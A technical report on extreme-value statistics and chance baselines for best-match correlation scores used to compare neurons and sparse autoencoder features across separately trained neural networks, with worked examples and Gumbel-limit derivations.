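# The maximum correlation over many candidate units: extreme-value statistics and chance baselines for matching features across neural networks

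## Comparing units across networks by their best match

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations. A neuron is one position in that list and has one value for each input. Training adjusts the network's weights, which start out random, until the outputs are good. Networks that differ only in their starting weights tend to perform about equally well after training. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four such image classifiers, whose accuracies all lay between 58.6% and 58.9%. They then asked whether such networks also compute the same things internally, or whether each computes a different set of signals that works about equally well.

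In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed a general claim they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." By a feature they mean a scalar function of the input, such as a signal that is high when an image contains a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal, since it consisted of curve detectors and a few other low-level features that had appeared in several families of vision model. If universality holds, what researchers learn by analyzing one network applies to others. If it mostly fails, they have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing.

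Whether separately trained networks learn the same circuits is still an open question. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* found a few hundred shared features per pair of large vision models, enough to retain 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, on how language models compare numbers, found a consistent circuit within the Qwen family and qualitatively different implementations in other families. Researchers usually test the narrower, prior claim that the networks learn the same features by looking in one network for a counterpart to each feature of the other.

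### Neurons and dictionary features

Individual neurons are often awkward objects for this test. In a small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is that the network represents more features than it has neurons and gives each feature its own combination of neurons. To recover the features, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activations as a weighted sum of directions:

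$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of activations on one token (a word or a fragment of a word), $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset, and each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a unit-length direction in activation space. The strength of feature $i$ on that token is $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which is zero or positive. The autoencoder's encoder computes these strengths, and the directions are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix. The training loss penalises both reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so that only a few features are active on any one token.

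The full set of directions forms a dictionary, and the number of directions is the dictionary width, which researchers choose. Bricken and colleagues extracted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features from the same layer of 512 neurons. This report uses "unit" to mean either one neuron or one feature of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, because the methods for matching neurons and for matching dictionary features are nearly the same.

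### A unit as a vector

The most common description of a unit is a record of its behaviour. The researcher runs both networks over the same $T$ inputs and writes down the unit's activation on each one. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, represented each neuron of a translation model in this way, as a vector with one entry for every word of an evaluation text. The usual measure of similarity between two such vectors $u$ and $v$, with means $\bar u$ and $\bar v$, is the Pearson correlation:

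$$\rho(u,v) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t-\bar u)(v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t}(u_t-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t}(v_t-\bar v)^2}}$$

The correlation between two units equals 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Li and colleagues chose it because it does not depend on the scale of the activations. They also tried mutual information, which also captures non-linear dependence, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

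Dictionary features have a second description, the decoder direction. For two directions $a$ and $b$ the standard measure is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The two measures are closely related, because the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors is their cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean. The vectors being compared differ greatly in dimension, though. An activation vector has one entry per input, often millions, while a decoder direction has one per dimension of the layer, typically hundreds or thousands.

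Decoder directions can be compared directly only when both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network and so share coordinate axes. In two separately trained networks, the third coordinate of one has no particular connection with the third coordinate of the other, so researchers compare activations instead. For example, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) paired the features of the language models Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m by activation correlation.

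### The best-match score and its early uses

Nothing in a network's structure tells the researcher which two units to compare. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary: shuffle them, shuffle their outgoing weights to suit, and the network computes the same function. The comparison therefore involves a search. The unit in the first network for which the researcher wants a match is the target, and every unit in the second network that could be the match is a candidate. With $M$ candidates $v_1,\dots,v_M$, the best-match score of a target $u$ is

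$$s(u) = \max_{1\le j\le M}\rho(u,v_j)$$

with the cosine in place of $\rho$ when the units are directions. Some authors take absolute values first, so that a strongly negative similarity also counts as a match. Several targets may end up with the same candidate, unlike in a one-to-one assignment, whose total the best matches always equal or exceed; *SharedSAE* (2026) uses them as an upper bound for that reason. The score also depends on which network supplies the targets. A candidate may be the best available match for some target and yet have a better match of its own elsewhere.

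Li and colleagues computed this maximum for every unit in a layer of one image classifier, searching over the units in the same layer of another and measuring correlations across the whole ImageNet validation set. The first layer had 96 candidates, and later convolutional layers had up to 384. First-layer scores ranged from near 1 down to about 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features and that the units with the lowest scores are specific to one network. The conclusion is hard to dispute for the best-matched units, since the image patches that most excited the paired units looked nearly alike. A score of 0.3 is harder to interpret, because it could come from a weak counterpart or could be what a search over 96 candidates returns for a unit with no counterpart.

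Dalvi and colleagues used the maximum correlation to find neurons that matter for a task, on the hypothesis that such neurons recur across models. They split their translation data into three parts, trained a model on each, and ranked the neurons of one model by their highest correlation with any neuron in the other models. To test the ranking, they set neurons to zero and measured the drop in BLEU, a standard score of translation quality. Removing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with half a point for the bottom 50. Rankings based on a single model, such as by variance, shared less than 10% of their top 50 with the cross-model ranking, and removing neurons in those orders lowered BLEU less.

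This is good evidence that the order of the scores is informative, but weak evidence about their level, because the ranking and the ablation results would be the same if every score were 0.2 too high. The level matters for any claim about how many units have a counterpart or how alike two networks are.

### Best matches between dictionaries

Work on sparse autoencoders has mostly looked at how high the best-match correlation is. Bricken and colleagues trained two small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) that differed only in the random seed, then trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on each. A feature for Arabic script in one dictionary had a best match of 0.91 in the other, measured over about 41 million tokens, and the matching feature also responded to Arabic script. The median best-match score was 0.72 across all features and 0.46 for the neurons of the same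 two models, which Bricken and colleagues described as significantly less similarity. The gap is large, but the search covered 4,096 candidates for each feature and only 512 for each neuron.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, extended the comparison to two architectures, the transformer Pythia-160M and the state space model Mamba. They recorded activations on a million tokens, with 24,576 features per layer, and found each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature. These maxima averaged 0.74. The same procedure gave 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from another random seed, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. Wang and colleagues treated the difference between the Mamba scores and the second Pythia's scores as the marginal effect of architecture, and called the results relatively strong evidence for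 universal features. The searches again differ in size, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, which gives about 590,000 candidates in Mamba and half as many in a Pythia model.

A high correlation does not prove that two features have the same meaning. Olah and colleagues warned that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could correlate highly and still be importantly different features. Wang and colleagues later inspected pairs of features and found that those with correlations close to 1 were mostly very simple features, active on individual tokens. Pairs of more complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features responded to the same theme.

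When two dictionaries come from the same network, researchers usually compare decoder directions and average the best matches into a single figure, the mean maximum cosine similarity. The question is then a narrower one, whether two autoencoders find the same features in one network. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, use absolute cosines. For dictionaries $A$ and $B$ with $m$ features each, the average in one direction is

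$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{1\le j\le m}\left|\cos(a_i,b_j)\right|$$

and they make the measure symmetric by also taking targets from $B$ and candidates from $A$. On a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M, with dictionaries of 16,384 features and three random seeds, ordinary training gave values of at most 0.32 among active features. A small penalty on the size of the autoencoder's weights raised this to about 0.7, though it also left most of the features dead. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports the same kind of nearest-neighbour average for dictionaries of about 65,000 features (and, confusingly, spells out the abbreviation MMCS as "mean min cosine similarity").

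Other authors apply a threshold to the maximum. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a feature counts as reappearing in another training run if its best match there has a cosine of at least 0.7, and the share of runs in which this happens estimates the feature's probability of reappearing. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same threshold but labels a feature stable only if it passes in every other run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, recurred across seeds. Such results lead them to doubt that these dictionaries recover a model's true features.

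Whether a mean of 0.32 is low depends on the baseline. The mean is an average of maxima, each the largest of up to 16,384 cosines, so it is not comparable to the average for single pairs of random directions. Jedryszek and Crook give that average, for another purpose, as an absolute cosine of about 0.035 in 512 dimensions. Comparing the two would make 0.32 look like substantial agreement.

### A worked example

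A small example has one target unit, four candidates and five tokens. Each unit has the activations 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, ordered so that the four candidates' correlations with the target average exactly zero.

| Unit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | |
| Candidate A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −0.1 |
| Candidate B | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
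| Candidate C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Candidate D | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −0.6 |

Each unit has mean 2. Centring the target gives (1, −1, −2, 0, 2), and centring candidate C gives (0, 1, −1, −2, 2). The products, token by token, are 0, −1, 2, 0 and 4, which sum to 5. Each centred vector has squared length 10, so the correlation is 5/10 = 0.5. The other three follow in the same way. (Centring makes a real difference: the cosine between the target and candidate D without it is 14/30, or about 0.47, although their correlation is −0.6.)

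The best-match score is 0.5, the maximum of −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.6. These correlations scatter around zero, and C has the highest one by chance, but a reader who saw only the score might think C was a fairly good counterpart to the target. The score ignores the other three values, including the −0.6 that brings their average to zero. With absolute values, the score would be 0.6 and the match would be D. Removing C would lower the signed score to 0.2, while adding a fifth candidate could raise it but never lower it.

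Interpreting a best-match score therefore requires a chance level, such as the random baselines that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses for neurons. The relevant level is the chance maximum, which is the best-match score expected when no candidate is a true counterpart of the target.

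## Why the best of many chance correlations is above zero

Suppose a target has no counterpart, and each candidate's correlation with it is as likely to be negative as positive. Each correlation averages zero, but the larger of two independent ones averages above zero, because it is negative only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time. With ten independent candidates, the best correlation is negative in about one search in a thousand.

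### From one correlation to the largest of M

Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a single chance correlation is at most $t$. The best-match score is at most $t$ only if every candidate's correlation is, and for independent candidates the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\max \le t) = F(t)^M$$

No correlation exceeds 1, so the expected maximum is

$$E[\max] = 1 - \int_{-1}^{1} F(t)^M\,dt$$

With one candidate, the integral equals 1 and the expectation is zero. Each additional candidate multiplies the integrand by another factor below 1, which shrinks the integral and raises the expectation. The formula is exact for any $M$, unlike the limiting laws for very large $M$, and $F$ is its only other input.

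Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, give the density of a chance correlation on $n$ inputs (the $T$ of the correlation formula above):

$$f(r) = \frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{n-1}{2}\right)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma\left(\frac{n-2}{2}\right)}\,(1-r^2)^{(n-4)/2}, \qquad -1<r<1$$

The gamma functions only make the total probability 1. The result holds when a candidate's activation vector has a spherical distribution, meaning that rotations leave it unchanged. The standard case is independent normal activations with mean zero and equal variance. The density is the same for every fixed target whose values are not all equal. Once the target is fixed, each correlation depends only on its own candidate, so independent candidates give independent correlations and $F(t)^M$ is exact.

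This is simpler than the problem Cai and Jiang studied, which concerns the coherence of a data matrix, the largest absolute correlation among all pairs of its columns. Those correlations are pairwise independent but not jointly independent. There are also far more of them, because 1,000 columns form 499,500 pairs, whereas one target has only 1,000 candidates. A threshold derived for coherence is therefore too high for a single target's best match.

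### Correlations as angles

The density has a geometric explanation. Centring a vector of $n$ activations removes one dimension, and dividing the result by its length places it on the unit sphere in $n-1$ dimensions. The correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their points on this sphere. A chance candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere on it.

If the target is at the north pole of the sphere, the points at angle $\theta$ from it form a ring of latitude with radius $\sin\theta$. In $p$ dimensions the ring's size is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{p-2}$, and so is the density of the angle. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) uses this density. Setting $p=n-1$ and changing variables to $r=\cos\theta$ gives a density proportional to $(1-r^2)^{(n-4)/2}$. When $n$ is large, almost all of the sphere lies close to the equator,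 which is at right angles to the target, so most chance correlations are small.

The variance of $r$ follows from the same geometry. If one coordinate axis points at the target, $r$ is a random point's coordinate along that axis. The squares of the point's $n-1$ coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/(n-1)$. Since $r$ averages zero, its variance is $1/(n-1)$. Cosines between decoder directions involve no centring, so the layer's dimension $d$ replaces $n-1$, the exponent becomes $(d-3)/2$, and the variance becomes $1/d$.

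The chance maximum measures how close the nearest of $M$ random points comes to the pole. On five inputs the density is a semicircle, and the formula gives an expected maximum of 0.52 for four candidates. Candidate C scored 0.5 in the worked example above, which also had four candidates and five tokens. That is about what chance alone produces, although C's activations were reorderings of 0 to 4 rather than normal values.

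### One hundred images and a thousand candidates

Suppose a researcher compares a target with 1,000 independent candidates on 100 images. Each correlation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{99}$, or about 0.1. Integrating the exact formula gives an expected maximum of 0.319. A normal curve with the same standard deviation would give 0.326, which is slightly too high because the exact density has thinner tails.

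| Correlation | Chance that one candidate exceeds it | Chance that the best of 1,000 exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.3% | almost certain |
| 0.30 | 0.12% | 70% |
| 0.32 | 0.059% | 44% |
| 0.40 | 0.0019% | 1.9% |

A correlation of 0.32 would be strong evidence of a relationship if the researcher had chosen the candidate in advance, since one that high arises by chance only about once in 1,700 tries. But a search over this many candidates would ordinarily find a best correlation of about that size by chance alone.

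The maximum also varies little from one search to the next. Its standard deviation is 0.033, and 90% of searches give a maximum between 0.27 and 0.38. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) argue that a result is hard to call impressive or even genuine if it falls below the 90th or 95th percentile of what the same search finds in unrelated data. In their example, which uses gene-expression data from 90 people, a model that picked 25 of 47,292 probes reached a correlation of 0.92 with the expression of one gene. They ask whether even this is better than chance, given how many sets of 25 probes the search could have chosen.

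The studies described so far use many more than 100 inputs. With a million independent inputs, the standard deviation of a chance correlation falls to 0.001, and the expected best of 1,000 candidates falls to about 0.003. But adding inputs removes only the chance correlation that comes from having too few of them. Two networks whose activations occupy the same few dimensions can produce high maximum correlations with any number of tokens, because their units are then random points on a low-dimensional sphere.

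### Averaging over targets and networks

Researchers often report the mean of many best-match scores, but averaging does not remove this upward bias. Chance errors in single correlations usually cancel when averaged because they fall on both sides of zero, but the search has already discarded the low ones. In the example, the mean score of 1,000 targets without counterparts has an expected value of 0.319, whether or not the scores are independent. If they are roughly independent, the standard error of that mean is about 0.001.

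A stable average therefore doesn't show that the chance level is low. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) reports mean maximum cosine similarities with a standard deviation close to zero across comparisons between seeds. Repeating the measurement would give nearly the same average each time, but this would also be true for random dictionaries.

Using several networks has the same limitation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* finds each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of four other networks, then averages the four scores. The average of four chance maxima varies less than a single one but is just as far above zero. The paper also reports a mean gap of only 0.049 between the highest and lowest of each neuron's four scores, and concludes that the correlations vary relatively little between networks. In the example with 100 images, the highest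 and lowest of four chance maxima would typically differ by about 0.07. The two settings differ too much to compare these numbers directly, but chance alone would also produce similar scores in every network.

Taking the maximum over several networks makes the bias larger. The ranking that Dalvi and colleagues used does this by pooling the candidates of all the other models into one search. In the example, pooling four networks of 1,000 units each would raise the chance maximum from 0.32 to 0.35.

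### Signed and absolute maxima

Some current studies use signed scores and others use absolute scores. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which pairs dictionary features of embedding models, requires a signed correlation of at least 0.7. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses the largest absolute cosine between decoder directions, with a threshold of 0.9.

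Taking absolute values is like adding the negative of each candidate to the pool. Let $q$ be the probability that a chance correlation exceeds $t$. By symmetry it falls below $-t$ equally often, so the largest absolute value among $M$ candidates is at most $t$ with probability $(1-2q)^M$. The largest signed value among $2M$ independent candidates is at most $t$ with probability $(1-q)^{2M} = (1-2q+q^2)^M$. The expressions in parentheses differ only by $q^2$, which is negligible in the range where the maximum falls. The absolute maximum over 1,000 candidates therefore behaves like the signed maximum over 2,000, and its expected value in the example is 0.34.

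In *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) simulated 60 observations of either 800 or 6,400 independent normal variables and recorded the largest absolute correlation between the first variable and the rest. Over 1,000 repetitions, the maxima were higher with 6,400 variables. The exact formula gives an expected maximum of 0.42 for 800 variables and 0.48 for 6,400.

The doubling assumes that chance correlations are symmetric about zero. Correlations between the activations of sparse dictionary features are not, because two features that are never negative and rarely active cannot have a strongly negative correlation. The sign convention therefore matters little for these activations, but it matters more for decoder directions, which can point in opposite ways.

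### When a true counterpart is among the candidates

So far every candidate has been unrelated to the target. Now add one true counterpart, whose correlation with the target over unlimited inputs would be $\rho$. On the actual inputs its correlation is some value $r_0$ scattered around $\rho$, and the best-match score is the larger of $r_0$ and the chance maximum of the other candidates. If $G(t)$ is the probability that $r_0$ is at most $t$, then

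$$P(\text{score}\le t) = G(t)\,F(t)^M$$

where $M$ now counts only the unrelated candidates. The table applies this to 100 inputs and 1,000 unrelated candidates, with normal activations throughout and a standard approximation for the distribution of $r_0$.

| True correlation ρ | Expected best-match score | Score minus 0.32 | Chance that a wrong candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterpart | 0.32 | 0.00 | – |
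| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 57% |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.48 | below 0.1% |

When $\rho$ is 0.5 or more, the true counterpart nearly always has the highest correlation, so the score is close to the counterpart's own correlation. As $\rho$ falls toward the chance maximum, the score depends on both the counterpart and the unrelated candidates. At 0.3 the score is about 0.05 too high on average, and at 0.2 it is 0.12 too high and barely distinguishable from the score of a target with no counterpart.

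When the true correlation is close to the largest chance correlation, the search can also pick the wrong unit. At a true correlation of 0.3, more than half of the searches return an unrelated unit even though the real counterpart is among the candidates. The unrelated unit's correlation would average zero on fresh inputs, so scoring the match on data that wasn't used to select it would expose the error.

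Fan, Han and Liu describe a more extreme case, in which the search may combine several candidates. With 60 observations and 6,400 variables, some combination of four unrelated variables correlates so strongly with the target that the two are practically indistinguishable. If the target were the expression of a gene that causes a disease, researchers could not use the data to distinguish it from a combination of four irrelevant genes.

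How often a chance correlation comes close to a real one depends on the field. In *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models*, Gong, Zhang and Liu (2017) use the largest absolute correlation to decide whether a regression needs another variable. They expect an important variable to have a larger correlation than the best spurious one unless the noise is very strong. They also prove that, with independent normal variables, their test detects a real correlate with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of observations grows, provided that the logarithm of the number of variables grows more slowly. This is reassuring when $\rho$ is fixed and data are plentiful. Feature matching is less favourable, because a feature's counterpart in another network may be only partial, and more data does not raise its true correlation.

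### Why subtracting the chance maximum overcorrects

Subtracting the chance maximum from every score gives the right answer on average only for targets that have no counterpart. The score is the larger of the true correlation and a chance term, not their sum, so subtraction makes the scores of real counterparts too low. In the third column of the table, a counterpart with a true correlation of 0.8, whose score needed no correction, ends up at 0.48, and one at 0.5 ends up at 0.18.

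The error carries over to averages. Suppose 30% of targets have a counterpart with a correlation of 0.8 and the rest have none. If the rest count as zero, the true mean is 0.24. The mean best-match score would be 0.46, which is far too high, and subtracting the chance score of 0.32 would give 0.14, which is too low. No single constant corrects both groups, because the bias is 0.32 for targets without a counterpart and almost zero for targets with one.

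*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses a subtraction of this kind. For neuron $i$ and $K$ other networks, it defines the excess correlation as

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(s_k(i)-b_k(i)\bigr)$$

where $s_k(i)$ is the neuron's best-match score in network $k$ and $b_k(i)$ is its best match among random mixtures of that network's neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT2-medium model have an excess above 0.5. As a test this is strict and sensible, since a neuron passes only by beating its own baseline by a wide margin. As an estimate of how many neurons have a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, it is too low. With a baseline of 0.32, for example, a neuron would need a raw score above 0.82 to count. Two neurons with equally good counterparts can also receive different excess values because their baselines differ.

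The chance maximum is better used as a threshold than subtracted from the score. In the example with 100 images, a score above 0.38, the 95th percentile of the chance maximum, is unlikely to come from a target without a counterpart. A raw correlation well above that level is a nearly unbiased estimate. The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 in the recent dictionary studies serve this purpose, as long as the chance maximum in their data is much lower. They miss true counterparts with moderate correlations, for which the best-match score is also least reliable.

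## The Gumbel limit and the conditions it needs

The exact formula $F(t)^M$ requires a new numerical integral for each number of candidates and inputs. For large $M$, extreme-value theory replaces it with one fixed curve and two constants, a shift and a scale. This shows directly how the chance maximum depends on $M$, but it requires conditions that sometimes fail in feature matching.

### Three possible limits

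The maximum of $M$ independent variables with the same distribution $F$ keeps rising as $M$ grows, so it needs rescaling before it can have a useful limit. The rescaled maximum is $(\max - b_M)/a_M$, where $b_M$ is a centring constant and $a_M$ a positive scale. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if this quantity converges to a distribution that is not concentrated on a single value, the limit has one of three forms, up to a further shift and rescaling.

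| Type | Limiting distribution function | Typical upper tail of a single variable |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | $\exp(-e^{-x})$ for all $x$ | Falls faster than any power, like the normal or exponential |
| Fréchet | $\exp(-x^{-\alpha})$ for $x>0$ | Falls like a power of $x$ |
| Weibull | $\exp(-(-x)^{\alpha})$ for $x\le 0$ | Stops at a finite maximum and thins out like a power near it |

Fisher and Tippett published their work on these limits in 1928. In 1943, Gnedenko established which distributions lead to which type of limit (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025, *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*).

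All three limits come from counting how many variables exceed a threshold. If each of the $M$ variables exceeds it with probability $\tau/M$, the expected number of exceedances is $\tau$. The probability that there are none is $(1-\tau/M)^M$, which approaches $e^{-\tau}$. *Gaussian Extremes* (2020) gives the general result that $M(1-F(u_M))$ tends to $\tau$ exactly when $P(\max\le u_M)$ tends to $e^{-\tau}$. Only the upper tail of $F$ matters, and we need thresholds for which the expected count has a simple limit. The Gumbel distribution arises when that limit is $e^{-x}$.

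A correlation cannot exceed 1, which rules out the Fréchet type. Which of the other two types applies depends on whether the number of inputs $n$ grows with $M$, and how fast. If $n$ is fixed, the density of a chance correlation near 1 is approximately proportional to a power of the distance to 1, so the maximum has a Weibull limit. If $n$ grows fast enough with $M$, the relevant part of the tail is close to normal and the limit is Gumbel.

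### The constants for normal variables

For $M$ independent standard normal variables, the threshold $u$ has to satisfy $M(1-\Phi(u)) \approx e^{-x}$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The normal tail is close to $\varphi(u)/u$ for large $u$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Write $u=\sqrt{2\ln M}-\delta$ with $\delta$ small. Then

$$M\,\frac{\varphi(u)}{u} \approx \frac{e^{\delta\sqrt{2\ln M}}}{\sqrt{4\pi\ln M}}\;e^{-\delta^2/2}$$

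Dropping the last factor, which tends to 1, and setting the rest equal to $e^{-x}$ gives $u=b_M+a_M x$ with

$$a_M=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}},\qquad b_M=\frac{1}{a_M}-\frac{a_M}{2}\,\ln(4\pi\ln M)$$

With these constants, $(\max-b_M)/a_M$ converges to the Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel variable has mean $\gamma\approx 0.577$ (Euler's constant) and standard deviation $\pi/\sqrt 6\approx 1.28$. The expected maximum is therefore about $b_M+\gamma/\sqrt{2\ln M}$. The spread of the maximum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{2\ln M}$ as $M$ grows.

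### One target against M candidates

Over many inputs, $\sqrt n\,r$ is close to a standard normal variable when the candidate is unrelated to the target. Squaring the correlations is convenient for absolute scores, because $|r|$ exceeds a level exactly when $r^2$ exceeds its square. Take the threshold $u^2 = 2\ln M-\ln\ln M+x$ for $n r^2$. One candidate exceeds it with probability

$$2\bigl(1-\Phi(u)\bigr)\approx\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}\approx\frac{e^{-x/2}}{M\sqrt\pi}$$

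Multiplying by $M$ gives the expected number of exceedances, and for independent candidates the counting argument gives the law:

$$P\bigl(n\max_j r_j^2-2\ln M+\ln\ln M\le x\bigr)\to\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\,e^{-x/2}\right)$$

The limit is a Gumbel distribution stretched by a factor of 2 and shifted by $-\ln\pi$. Its mean is $2\gamma-\ln\pi$, or about 0.01, so the average of $\max r^2$ is very nearly $(2\ln M-\ln\ln M)/n$. For 32,768 candidates and a million independent inputs, the largest absolute correlation is about 0.0043.

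Solving the law for $x$ also gives a threshold. With no counterpart among the candidates, the largest squared correlation exceeds

$$\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(2\ln M-\ln\ln M-\ln\pi-2\ln\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\epsilon}\Bigr)$$

with probability about $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.05$, the threshold for the same example corresponds to an absolute correlation of 0.0048. For signed scores, $M/2$ takes the place of $M$.

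### All pairs of columns

The better-known result in this area describes the coherence $L$ of a data matrix with $p$ columns, which takes the maximum over all pairs of them. Jiang proved in 2004 that it has a Gumbel-type limit when $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion and the entries have enough finite moments. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, restated the law in terms of $p$ and extended it to much larger $p$:

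$$P\bigl(nL^2-4\ln p+\ln\ln p\le y\bigr)\to\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{8\pi}}\,e^{-y/2}\right)$$

The leading term is $4\ln p$ instead of the one-target law's $2\ln M$, and the constant is $1/\sqrt{8\pi}$ instead of $1/\sqrt\pi$. Both differences come from the number of pairs. Substituting $M=p^2/2$ into the one-target law turns $2\ln M$ into $4\ln p-2\ln 2$, while $\ln\ln M$ approaches $\ln\ln p+\ln 2$. The $\ln 2$ terms combine into a shift of $3\ln 2$, which multiplies the constant by $e^{-(3\ln 2)/2}=1/\sqrt 8$ and so changes $1/\sqrt\pi$ to $1/\sqrt{8\pi}$.

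The correlations therefore behave as if they were all independent, although they are not. Cai and Jiang's proofs use the Chen–Stein method, which bounds the error of treating the number of correlations above a threshold as a Poisson count. The bound depends on how often two pairs that share a column both exceed the threshold. When the columns have spherical distributions, the correlations of two such pairs are independent, so both exceed the threshold rarely enough to ignore.

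With 1,000 columns and a million inputs, the all-pairs law predicts a largest absolute correlation of about 0.0049, more than 40% above the 0.0034 expected for one target among 1,000 candidates.

The all-pairs law fits simulated data reasonably well at realistic sizes. In *Coherence of high-dimensional random matrices in a Gaussian case*, Boucher, Chauveau and Zani (2021) generated 200 matrices at each of several sizes, with $n$ from 2,000 to 5,000 and 44,112 columns at $n=4{,}000$. Nearby columns depended on one another, and the closest pairs were left out of the maximum. The distribution of the maximum was close to the limit and got closer as $n$ grew.

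### When the search reaches too far into the tail

Both laws treat a chance correlation as a normal variable with variance $1/n$. The true tail is thinner, roughly proportional to $(1-r^2)^{n/2}$, whereas the normal tail is proportional to $e^{-nr^2/2}$. Since $\ln(1-r^2)=-r^2-r^4/2-\dots$, the ratio of the true tail to the normal tail is about $e^{-nr^4/4}$. The laws hold only if this ratio is close to 1 at the level the maximum reaches.

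For the coherence, that level is $r^2\approx 4\ln p/n$, and the ratio is $e^{-4(\ln p)^2/n}$, which tends to 1 only if $\ln p$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. Cai and Jiang proved in their work on phase transitions that this is the exact boundary for spherical columns. Earlier results covered only $\ln p=o(n^{1/3})$, meaning $\ln p$ becomes negligible relative to $n^{1/3}$.

If $\ln p$ stays close to $\alpha\sqrt n$, the ratio converges to $e^{-4\alpha^2}$, which shifts the limiting distribution to the left by $8\alpha^2$. If $\ln p$ is close to $\beta n$, the coherence tends to $\sqrt{1-e^{-4\beta}}$ instead of zero. This limit comes from setting $p^2(1-r^2)^{n/2}$ equal to 1 and solving for $r$. The same calculations with $M$ candidates in place of $p^2/2$ pairs give the right-hand column of the table.

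| Size of the search | Coherence of $p$ columns | One target, $M$ candidates |
|---|---|---|
| $\ln p$ or $\ln M$ is $o(\sqrt n)$ | Law above, unchanged | Law above, unchanged |
| About $\alpha\sqrt n$ | Limit shifts left by $8\alpha^2$ | Limit shifts left by $2\alpha^2$ |
| About $\beta n$ | $L\to\sqrt{1-e^{-4\beta}}$ | Largest $\lvert r\rvert\to\sqrt{1-e^{-2\beta}}$ |
| Grows faster than $n$ | $L\to 1$ | Largest $\lvert r\rvert\to 1$ |

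Cai and Jiang also found a form of the law that needs no shift. The quantity $n\ln(1-L^2)+4\ln p-\ln\ln p$ has the same limit for every $p$ with $\ln p=o(n)$, because the expansion of the logarithm already includes the higher powers of $r$.

With a million independent inputs and 32,768 candidates, $\ln M/\sqrt n$ is 0.01 and the shift is negligible. In the earlier example of 100 images and 1,000 candidates, the ratio is 0.69 and the shift is 0.95. The law gives a root-mean-square maximum of 0.345 without the shift and 0.331 with it. The exact value, 0.339, lies between them because other corrections of similar size partly offset the shift.

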